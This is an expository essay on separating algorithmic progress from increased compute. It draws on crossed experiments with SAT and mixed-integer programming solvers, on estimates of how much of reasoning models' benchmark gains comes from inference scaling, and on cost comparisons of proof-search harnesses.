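A compute-equivalent gain is a single number only if the two curves are parallel. Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, explains why they often aren't. Developers design each chess program for the computers of its time, so part of a new program's advantage appears only on a large machine.

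Christiano proposed measuring the gain with two matches between an old program and a new one. The first would run the old program on its original hardware and find how little compute the new program needs to beat it. The second would run the new program on modern hardware and find how much compute the old program needs to keep up. Christiano imagined that the old program might need 100 times as much compute as the new one in the first match and 10,000 times as much in the second. The smaller factor would measure progress on the task the old program was built for, and the larger one would also include adaptation to bigger computers.

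In language model training, too, an algorithm's advantage can depend on the compute budget. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind current models, needed 6.3 times less training compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

The measured gain from a better algorithm also depends on the target score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed to train an image classifier halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for a target of 88%. Early methods could reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, but might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. Anyone who reports a compute-equivalent gain on a mathematics benchmark should therefore give the budget or the score at which it holds.

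### When the argument fails

If the old method's curve has gone flat, extra compute could not have matched the new method's score. For example, the small Qwen model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained to be brief stayed at 56.5% on AIME problems from 16,000 tokens upwards. If another method scored 70% with 64,000 tokens, letting this model write longer answers would not have closed the gap. Several separate attempts might have, so the developer would need to test that too. When extra compute cannot close the gap, the compute-equivalent gain is infinite, and the vertical gain is more useful.

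A larger budget is also a weak explanation for large differences. If each tenfold increase in budget adds 10 points, a 40-point improvement would need 10,000 times the budget. If the two budgets differ by at most a factor of 100, the larger budget can explain no more than 20 of the 40 points. A rough limit on the ratio between the budgets can therefore be enough to show that something else improved, though it might be the model rather than the method.

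One extra measurement is sometimes enough to put a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. If the new method at $10 per problem beats the old one at $100, the gain is more than 10, as long as the old method doesn't get worse with a larger budget. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* does the same with models, comparing a small model that has an improvement with a larger one that lacks it.

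Unequal budgets can also hide progress. Suppose the old method solves 50% at $100 per problem and the new one solves 45% at $5, so the new method looks worse by score alone. If the old method gains 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, it would solve only 37% at $5, which puts the new method 8 points ahead at a matched budget. The old method would need about $32 to reach 45%, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 6.3. Developers of efficient methods therefore have as much reason to want matched budgets as people who are sceptical of expensive methods.

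### Dividing the credit between method and compute

Even complete data may not give a unique answer to how much of an improvement came from the method. Suppose researchers run both methods at both budgets and get these success rates:

| | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20% | 30% |
| New method | 35% | 70% |

Success rises by 50 points, from 20% with the old method at the low budget to 70% with the new method at the high budget. If one changes the method first, success rises to 35% before the larger budget brings it to 70%, so the method gets credit for 15 points and compute for 35. If one raises the budget first, success rises to 30% before the new method brings it to 70%, so compute gets credit for 10 points and the method for 40. The method's share of the gain is therefore 30% or 80%, depending on which change comes first.

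The new method makes better use of the larger budget. At the low budget, switching from the old method to the new one adds 15 points. Keeping the old method and moving to the larger budget adds 10. Making both changes adds 50 points, which is 25 more than the sum of the separate gains.

Erdil and Besiroglu dealt with this problem by averaging over all possible orders, a technique from game theory called the Shapley value. In the example, this attributes 27.5 points to the method and 22.5 to compute. The average treats the two causes evenly, but it doesn't correspond to any choice a user faces. Someone with the high budget gains 40 points by switching methods, and someone with the low budget gains 15. Reporting all four numbers is more informative.

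A comparison of published results usually has only two scores, say 20% for the old method and 70% for the new one. From those scores alone, any share of the 50-point gain could be due to a larger budget rather than a better algorithm.

### Old and new solvers on old and new computers

A crossed experiment, which runs each method at each budget, is the cleanest test of whether a gain came from the method. The design predates current AI systems. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) applied it to logical satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

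Researchers ran three SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a PC from 1999 and a computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The 2019 computer could perform more operations in that time, so using it was like having a larger compute budget. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Solver | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
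| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of the old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of the new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. Each combination solved 124 problems if we count those solved by at least one of its three solvers. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

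The order of attribution makes a large difference here too. The average rose by 138 problems in total. The solvers account for 41 of those problems (30%) if they are changed first, and 111 (80%) if the computer is changed first. These percentages happen to match the invented example above.

Testing only one solver would have given a misleading picture of how much hardware helps. Twenty years of hardware improvements let Grasp solve only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern machines. A test at a single budget would have missed this change in ranking.

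The design probably understates the progress in hardware. To keep conditions comparable, Fichte and colleagues limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory, although the new computer had 128 gigabytes, and used only solvers that do one thing at a time. Their results are for problems of intermediate difficulty. They rejected one collection because a modern solver finished almost everything in it within a second, and passed over recent competition problems because some were too large for the old PC.

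### Twenty years of mixed-integer programming

A second experiment was on mixed-integer programming, which means finding the lowest cost (or the highest value of some other quantity) under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Scheduling problems often take this form. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared commercial solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020, using the fastest solver of each generation for each problem.

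To measure the hardware's contribution, Koch and colleagues used a part of the solver CPLEX that ran equally fast in its old and new versions, the code for network flow problems. On 16 such problems, it took an average of 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern Intel i7, a factor of about 20. When they kept the rest of the i7 busy with other work, the average rose to 121 seconds and the factor fell to about nine.

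Both generations of solvers ran on the i7, with a limit of 24 hours, to compare their algorithms on the same hardware. On the 105 mixed-integer problems that both generations could finish, the new solvers were about 50 times as fast on average. On linear programs, which have no whole-number restriction, they were about nine times as fast. Multiplying by the hardware factor of 20 gives total speed-ups of about 1,000 for mixed-integer problems and 180 for linear programs.

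The new solvers do not run on the old 32-bit computer, so Koch and colleagues could measure progress in only one order, by moving to the new machine and then changing the solver. Erdil and Besiroglu incorrectly describe the study as running new solvers on old hardware as well as the reverse. The total of 1,000 that Koch and colleagues report also assumes that the hardware factor from the network problems applies to mixed-integer problems in general. In nine direct comparisons between an old solver on the Pentium and a new one on the i7, the speed-up ranged from 33 to 43,725. For the problem with the largest speed-up, the solving time fell from 32 hours to less than three seconds.

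### Problems that more time would not have solved

The average speed-up leaves out the most important change, which is that the new solvers can finish many problems the old ones could not finish within a day. Of the 240 problems in the newest test set, the old solvers left 149 unfinished after a day, even on the new computer. The new solvers finished those 149 in an average of 104 seconds (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of the slowest cases).

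The old solvers solved only 14 more problems when the time limit was raised twelvefold, from two hours to 24. The number solved was barely rising with more time, so it is very unlikely that any realistic budget could have reproduced the new solvers' results. This is good evidence that, in practice, a larger budget does not explain every improvement.

Flat curves also make a single speed-up figure almost arbitrary, because the result depends on how one counts failures. Koch and colleagues show this for the same test set:

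| Time counted for each failure | Speed-up with a 1-hour limit | Speed-up with a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit | 37 | 335 |
| Ten times the time limit | 226 | 1,647 |

They reported the factor of 50 for problems that both generations solved and listed the newly solvable problems separately. Results on a mathematics benchmark need to be reported the same way when the old method fails on most of the problems. Otherwise a developer could report a compute-equivalent gain of almost any size by choosing how much weight to give the failures.

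Rates from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, with hardware held fixed, mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a speedup of roughly 700,000 times, whereas Koch and colleagues found a speedup of 50 times in about 20 years. The two figures cover different problems and periods, and the smaller one excludes every problem the old solvers couldn't finish. The larger figure may be too low, because the test stopped every solver at a maximum search time. Older solvers probably reached that limit more often, which would have made them look faster than they were.

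### What researchers have done since

Later work on SAT has extended the comparison of solvers but not the crossed design. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) tested 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022 on one type of computer from 2016, after repairing the older ones so that they would run. For each solver, they plotted a budget curve showing how many problems it had solved at every moment up to 5,000 seconds. Newer solvers generally did better on all six problem sets.

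One objection is that developers tune new solvers on past competition problems. Biere and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they have an interest in the outcome, since all of them have helped run the competitions or entered them. Their best answer is that the newer solvers also did better on problems from 2002, which developers of recent solvers are unlikely to have used for tuning. The curves also show another way a time limit can mislead. A solver from 2016 changes its strategy after 2,500 seconds, and it then quickly solved many more of the 2002 problems. A test that stopped at 2,000 seconds would have missed this.

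*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speed-up in mixed-integer programming since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, from algorithms and hardware combined. It also notes growing use of GPUs for linear programs. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used GPUs in 2020. An algorithm written for a GPU can't run on a computer without one, so the new algorithm can't be timed on the old hardware.

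A recent study in genetics has exactly this gap. Innocenti (2026), in *Minimal Absent Words Ten Years Later*, compared programs that list the DNA sequences missing from a genome even though all their shorter parts occur in it. The language model Claude designed and wrote the newest of them, mawmetal. For human chromosome 1, the running times on two laptops included:

| Program | Laptop from 2012 | Laptop from 2021 |
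|---|---|---|
| Pinho and colleagues' program (2009) | 1,456 seconds | 212 seconds |
| MAW (2014) | 575 seconds | 306 seconds |
| bwtman (2017) | 131 seconds | 56 seconds |
| mawmetal (2026) | cannot run | 1.1 seconds |

The older programs all ran two to seven times as fast on the newer laptop as on the 2012 one, and mawmetal ran 49 times as fast as the best of them on that newer laptop. Mawmetal relies on a GPU that shares its memory with the main processor, which the 2012 laptop doesn't have. Innocenti did not measure how much of the gain came from the GPU and how much from the new way of dividing up the work. Nobody could have adopted the program before the hardware, so the credit can't be divided according to which came first.

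The first two rows also show that MAW was the faster of the two algorithms on the old laptop and the slower on the new one. The exact times on the old laptop are uncertain, since the 2009 program nearly filled the laptop's memory and its two runs took 946 and 1,967 seconds, but both runs were slower than MAW.

Crossed experiments are easier with language models in one respect, because a developer can set any token budget in software and doesn't need to find a working 20-year-old computer. The old method's score at the high budget matters most for the confounding argument. However, the developer of the new method would usually have to pay for that run, and a good score for the old method would weaken the case for the new one.

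## How much of the models' progress comes from spending more per problem

A crossed experiment is hard to run on whole generations of language models because older models usually stop after a short answer and can't make much use of a current model's budget. Researchers have instead used public benchmark data to estimate how much of the models' progress came from spending more per problem. For practice problems in the style of the AIME, one estimate is 92% and another is 15%.

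Both estimates concern reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. The main technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in late 2024. Reasoning models are better at mathematics than their predecessors, but they write many more tokens per problem.

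### A tenfold gain, split in half

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to score as well as o1. This is a compute-equivalent gain.

For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much training compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score, then divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the ratio was about 9. They repeated this for MATH level 5 (competition problems for high-school students) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems in the style of the AIME), and for other pairs of models. The ratios ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute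 to train than their predecessors, so extra training compute explains very little of the gain.

Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking", to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They calculated its gain over 3.5 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, then divided the larger gain by the smaller to find how much the extra thinking contributed. Training and thinking contributed roughly equally. Since these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

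Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. Even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from longer answers. They also ignored other improvements in training methods within the GPT series, so they probably underestimated the total gain.

### The same models, counted by tokens

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), used the same data to account for those extra tokens. Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores at several thinking budgets against the average number of tokens it wrote. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line. Reading that line at 3.5 Sonnet's token count shows what the new model would have scored if it had written no more than the old one. The total gain then divides into two parts:

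gain from training = new model's score at the old token count − old model's score

gain from longer thinking = new model's best score − new model's score at the old token count

On MATH level 5, these came to 6 and 28 percentage points, so longer thinking accounts for 28/34, or 82%.

| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
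| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 92% figure results partly from the choice of a straight line. No score can fall below zero, so the true curve has to flatten near the bottom, and a flatter curve would probably put training's contribution above 4 points. Ord reports that with any S-shaped curve, training still contributes much less than thinking.

Most of the disagreement with Ho and Berg comes from how each analysis treats the longer answers that 3.7 Sonnet writes by default. On MATH level 5, the model gained 28 points from about 30 times as many tokens, or 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, writing two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg attribute those points to training, which would bring training's share to 12 to 15 points out of 34, or about 40%.

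Both analyses base their split between training and longer thinking on one pair of models from one company. If 3.7 Sonnet had other improvements that Anthropic didn't announce, Ord's method would count them as gains from training, so the true share of the gains from longer thinking would be even higher.

### Learning to use long reasoning

Ord calculates the gain from training first, then the gain from the larger budget. As with the solvers and computers in the previous section, the order affects how much of the gain is attributed to each. A complete comparison would also need 3.5 Sonnet's score with 30 times as many tokens, which neither analysis includes. Suppose the extra tokens would have raised its score on MATH level 5 by 5 points. Calculating the budget's gain first would then attribute 5 points to the budget and 29 to training, reducing the budget's share from 82% to 15%.

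If the old model couldn't have used the extra tokens, long reasoning is arguably an algorithmic advance, because the new model learned to use them and the larger bill is a consequence. Ord accepts that the training taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord, likewise says that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, in large part because they can use longer outputs productively.

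Ord's figure is the right one for predicting costs. Users limited to the old number of tokens would lose 28 of the 34 points. But the figure doesn't show that Anthropic could have gained those 28 points by spending more on the old model.

The benefit of reasoning training thus grows with the budget, from 6 points at the old token count to 34 points at thirty times as many tokens. Researchers have studied the same pattern in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates it with invented numbers for mixtures of experts, which might save 10% of the compute in a small training run but make a very large one four times as efficient.

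Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, tested several techniques on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three of them, which help at any model size, gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no training gain at that size, though it is important in large models. Josephson estimates that methods that need large amounts of compute, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives, account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in the history of language models. The experiments measured how well the model predicts text and did not cover methods that use more compute at inference.

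*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar breakdown for 2012 to 2023, in which training efficiency rose 6,930-fold. Scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 2,700, and changes that help at any scale account for the remaining factor of only about 2.6. Someone who kept to a 2012 compute budget would have seen very little of this progress.

Even so, research on a fixed budget may not have to be slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favor large budgets because their budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for different methods. The same could be true of inference, since a company that expects to spend more per problem has reason to train its models to use long reasoning.

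### Time trends with cost held fixed

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compared many models instead of one pair. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and for GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models.

They then fitted two equations, where t is time in years:

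logit(score) = a + b·t

logit(score) = a′ + b′·t + c·log(cost)

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. In the first equation, b is the yearly rate of progress without accounting for cost. In the second, b′ is the yearly rate among models that cost the same to run. If b′ is much smaller than b, much of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending, and the share that did is (b − b′)/b.

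Gundlach and colleagues excluded from their main sample every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier and are the ones a cost-conscious user would choose.

| Benchmark | Data points | b | b′ | Share that went with higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |
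| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |

At the first rate, a score of 50% on the science test would rise to 79% in a year, compared with 66% at the fixed-cost rate. On the mock AIME, the corresponding scores are 93% and 90%, so holding the cost fixed makes little difference there.

The 15% is a rough figure. The standard error of b on the mock AIME is 0.63, which is larger than the drop of 0.40 from b to b′. The result also depends on which models are included. Among the seven data points for models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference. Among the five for the mock AIME, it made progress look faster, because the fitted equation had more expensive models scoring lower. Five points are too few to separate two causes that both changed over time, so we can conclude very little from this about the record-setting models.

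Gundlach and colleagues also compared the trend for record-setting models with the cost-adjusted trend for the Pareto frontier. On GPQA Diamond, the record-setting models improved 48% faster. By this comparison, about a third of their progress was associated with higher costs, rather than the half that the table suggests. A third to a half is a safer summary for this science test than either number alone.

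### Why 92% and 15% can both be right

Ord used the same mock AIME benchmark as Gundlach and colleagues, but he counted tokens and they counted dollars, and the price of a token fell a lot over the period. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens per problem at $10 per million, and a model from a year later writes 10,000 tokens at $1 per million. Both cost one cent per problem. Ord's method would count the later model as using ten times as much effort, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' regression would count any higher score as progress at fixed cost.

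A comparison of one pair of models also shows only the first step of a longer process. When a company releases a model that reasons 30 times as long as the one before, users pay for all the extra tokens. Over the following months, developers train smaller models to imitate that reasoning and other models to reason more briefly. The regression covers 20 months and many companies, so it includes these cheaper successors, and their results count as progress over time.

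Gundlach and colleagues explain the small effect on contest mathematics differently. They say the models gained from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise inference costs. But Ord's result for the same benchmark suggests that reinforcement learning helped there mostly by making answers longer, so cheaper tokens seem a better explanation.

Neither method measures operations. Tokens are probably a fair substitute when comparing 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, if Ho and Berg are right that the two are versions of the same model. But tokens are a poor substitute across 93 models of different sizes, so dollars were the better choice for that comparison.

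### Prices fall while bills rise

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. The best estimates were 5.3 for GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 for the mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched the performance of a $1.00 model from about three months earlier.

To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked at open models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep profit margins thin. The price for open models fell by a factor of 4.6 per year on the science test and 4.7 on the mock AIME. Hardware costs fell by 30% per year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by that factor leaves 3.2 and 3.3, so they estimated algorithmic progress at about a factor of 3 per year. They counted everything except hardware and margins as algorithmic, including better training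 data.

This estimate holds only for open models on the Pareto frontier. Across all open models, the same calculation gives 1.9 on the mock AIME and 0.85 on the science test, which would mean efficiency on that test got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers also design models for speed and for other tasks, so models off the frontier may have improved in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticizes the estimate for relying on two benchmarks and a small selection of open models over a short period.

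Over the same 20 months, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even while prices fall. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a new record takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much as the last one. Matching last year's score still costs much less than before.

Other estimates of the fall in price vary widely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) did the same for a combined index of several tests. Two economic studies, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), adjusted market prices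 for model quality.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Quality of the model, per token | 2.1 times |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Quality of the model | 3.4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on the mock AIME | 11.7 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Score on five benchmarks | 13 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Score on mathematics benchmarks | 16 to 19 times |
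| Ruiloba Portilla | Score on a combined index | 73 times (median) |

The highest estimate is also the least stable. When Ruiloba Portilla replaced the median with a precision-weighted average, the yearly fall became 32,000-fold. Leaving out one threshold, which the very expensive o1 had distorted, reduced it to 27-fold.

The rate also depends on how recently models first reached a score. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score fell 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins.

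Price cuts on existing models explain little of the overall trend. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that these models' posted prices fell 14% per year in a simple average but rose about 11% when weighted by use. The large savings came from switching to newer models.

A newer model can reach the same score for less money even if each of its tokens costs more. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. Epoch AI, which develops the benchmark, calculates that the cost fell by a factor of about 3 in those eight months, or roughly 5 per year. Token use fell by a factor of almost 9, so each token must have cost about three times as much.

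Zhu found that users don't always see these savings. The price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. This result is tentative, because removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moved the quality-adjusted price trend by 0.49, compared with a total yearly fall of 0.73, though it hardly changed Zhu's ranking of the models.

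The falling price of old results also doesn't measure progress on new ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two solutions to Erdős problems had no earlier price for comparison.

### Larger problems and the cost of a person

The estimates so far treat every increase in spending alike. Redwood Research, which measures AI cost as a fraction of human cost, objects that some of the increase only reflects larger tasks. In its model, cost at first rises in proportion to task size, as it does for a person. Beyond some size, each doubling of the task takes much more than twice the compute, perhaps eight times as much. Redwood Research counts only this steeper part as inference scaling, and a better model can take on larger tasks before reaching it. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came from this kind of improvement, but its graphs use invented data.

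The objection applies even to a fixed benchmark, where the human cost of the whole set stays the same. For example, a benchmark might have one problem that takes a person an hour and another that takes ten hours. An old model costs $1 to run on each problem and solves only the first. A new model costs $1 on the first and $10 on the second, and solves both. The cost of the benchmark rises from $2 to $11, though the new model still costs only $1 for each hour a person would need. Comparing costs on problems that both models solve would test for this. Ord and Gundlach et al. both used totals or averages for whole benchmarks, so their results can't rule out that some of the extra spending went to larger problems.

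The AIME, a mathematics contest, gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At $50 an hour, that time costs $10 per problem. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs 3 cents, or 0.3% of the human cost, and an answer 30 times as long costs 90 cents, or 9%. If the model needs the longer answer to solve the same problem, this is inference scaling by Redwood Research's definition. Another thirtyfold increase would bring the model's cost to $27, more than the student's $10.

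Research problems are harder to judge, because nobody knows what a human solution would have cost. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problem 126 for $247 in its benchmark run. If a mathematician would have needed at least a month, or $8,000 at $50 an hour, the model's cost was at most about 3% of the human cost. Including the model's failed attempts on the rest of the list raises the cost to about $10,100 per solution, which is more than the mathematician's month. But that comparison favors the mathematician, because it leaves out the unrecorded months that mathematicians spent on Erdős problems without solving them.

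The objection is therefore most useful when we know how long the problem takes humans. For open problems, the human cost is unknown, so the same AI result can look either very cheap or very expensive by comparison. Redwood Research also expects proofs in Lean to allow almost unlimited extra compute with very poor returns, so a model that solves a problem may have been far into the part of its curve where extra compute helps little.

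### Estimates for models of 2026

No one appears to have published an estimate for models released in 2026 that separates the effect of longer thinking from that of better training, as Ord did, or that compares trends over time with and without cost held fixed. The price data from Gundlach and colleagues end in November 2025, and Ord's models are older.

Roodman and Bye report that in mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less than an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. This shows that the price of a given score kept falling, but not how much of the year's progress on harder problems depended on larger budgets.

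Ruiloba Portilla comes closer to an answer with an analysis published in August 2026. It groups models by the half-year of their release and plots the average score of the ten best in each range of token use. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, which agrees with the AI Security Institute's results for models up to March 2026. Scores also generally peaked at higher token counts in newer models, including on AIME problems. Better use of tokens and higher spending therefore both contributed, but the analysis doesn't measure how much each did. It also counts tokens regardless of model size, so it doesn't measure the number of operations used.

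Ord wanted to know how ten times as much reinforcement learning would move a model's curve of score against tokens. Comparing public models doesn't isolate this effect, because each new release also includes other improvements. The best public evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME problems, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

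Epoch AI doubts that number because OpenAI left the values off the compute axes and the graphs have few points. It also cites smaller experiments in which a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the gain per tenfold increase in compute. If the same were true for a model like o1, the factor would be closer to 100 than to 10,000.

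## Whether elaborate proof-search systems beat simple ones at equal cost

When two systems run the same model on the same budget, any difference in their scores has to come from the harness. Elaborate harnesses direct the model to plan, split a theorem into lemmas, or continue the most promising of many unfinished attempts. A simple harness gives the model the problem and a checker and lets it keep trying. In recent comparisons that held the model or the budget fixed, simple harnesses have done surprisingly well.

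### How the rival designs work

In a plain loop, the model edits a proof, Lean checks it, and the model reads the errors and tries again. The h1 harness runs this loop on a single Lean file, compiling it after every change. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate checker examines it. If the checker rejects it, a second language model call summarizes what worked and what failed in the conversation, and the next round starts from that summary and the current file. The model may plan or split the theorem into lemmas, but the harness doesn't require it to.

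Other systems build the plan into the harness. Goedel-Architect writes a blueprint of lemmas and gives each one to a separate agent. LEVER (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps several plans at once and estimates what each would cost to finish. It adds up the estimated costs of a plan's lemmas, since the plan needs all of them, and takes the cheapest plan's total as the cost of the theorem, since one plan is enough. Suppose one plan needs two lemmas, estimated at $0.10 and $0.30, and another needs a single lemma, estimated at $0.50. LEVER starts on the first plan. If an attempt at the $0.30 lemma fails and its estimate rises to $0.60, the first plan's total becomes $0.70, and LEVER switches to the second.

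Evolutionary systems keep a population of candidates and ask the model to improve the better ones. For problems about mathematical constructions, the candidates are programs, and each gets a numerical score, such as the total radius of the circles it packs into a square. CodeEvolve (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) runs several populations side by side. It usually picks a high-scoring program, shows the model a few others to draw on, and asks for a targeted change. Occasionally it copies good programs from one population to another.

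Proofs are harder to evolve, because Lean reports only whether a proof is complete and not whether an unfinished one is promising. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus has a cheaper model rank seven unfinished proofs at a time and turns the rankings into ratings like those of chess players. It then chooses the proof with the highest value of

score = q + 0.2·√V/(v + 1),

where q is the proof's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the system has already chosen it, and V is the total number of choices so far. After 100 choices, an untried proof with the lowest rating scores 2.0, and the top-rated proof scores 1.2 if the system has chosen it nine times. The formula therefore makes the system try neglected ideas before it returns to its favorites.

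### Evolving programs against plain sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether evolution helps with mathematical constructions. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, with two baselines on nine problems from AlphaEvolve's published set. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling works in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. The central idea of evolution is to favor higher-scoring programs when generating new ones, which neither baseline does. Each method had $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, but the baselines used only the largest model, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with two cheaper ones.

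Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These counts include ties, which makes the baselines look a little better than they were:

| Baseline | Baseline better | Tie | ShinkaEvolve better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling was somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve, and sequential sampling was about as good. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a lead of four to three could easily reverse in a second run. The result shows that the extra machinery brought no clear benefit at this budget, but not that sampling is better. The baselines also finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

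The ranking excludes AlphaEvolve because its budget is unknown and probably much larger. Its published result is far ahead on one problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. That gap could come from AlphaEvolve's design, its budget or advice from its developers.

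Advice in the prompt can strongly affect a system's results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes the best known result and suggestions such as placing larger circles near the center. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just stated the problem. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave every method the same minimal prompts, to avoid attributing the benefits of the prompt writer's knowledge of geometry to the search algorithm.

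The choice of what to search over mattered even more. For a problem called the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large. This advance in method came from people rather than from any of the search algorithms.

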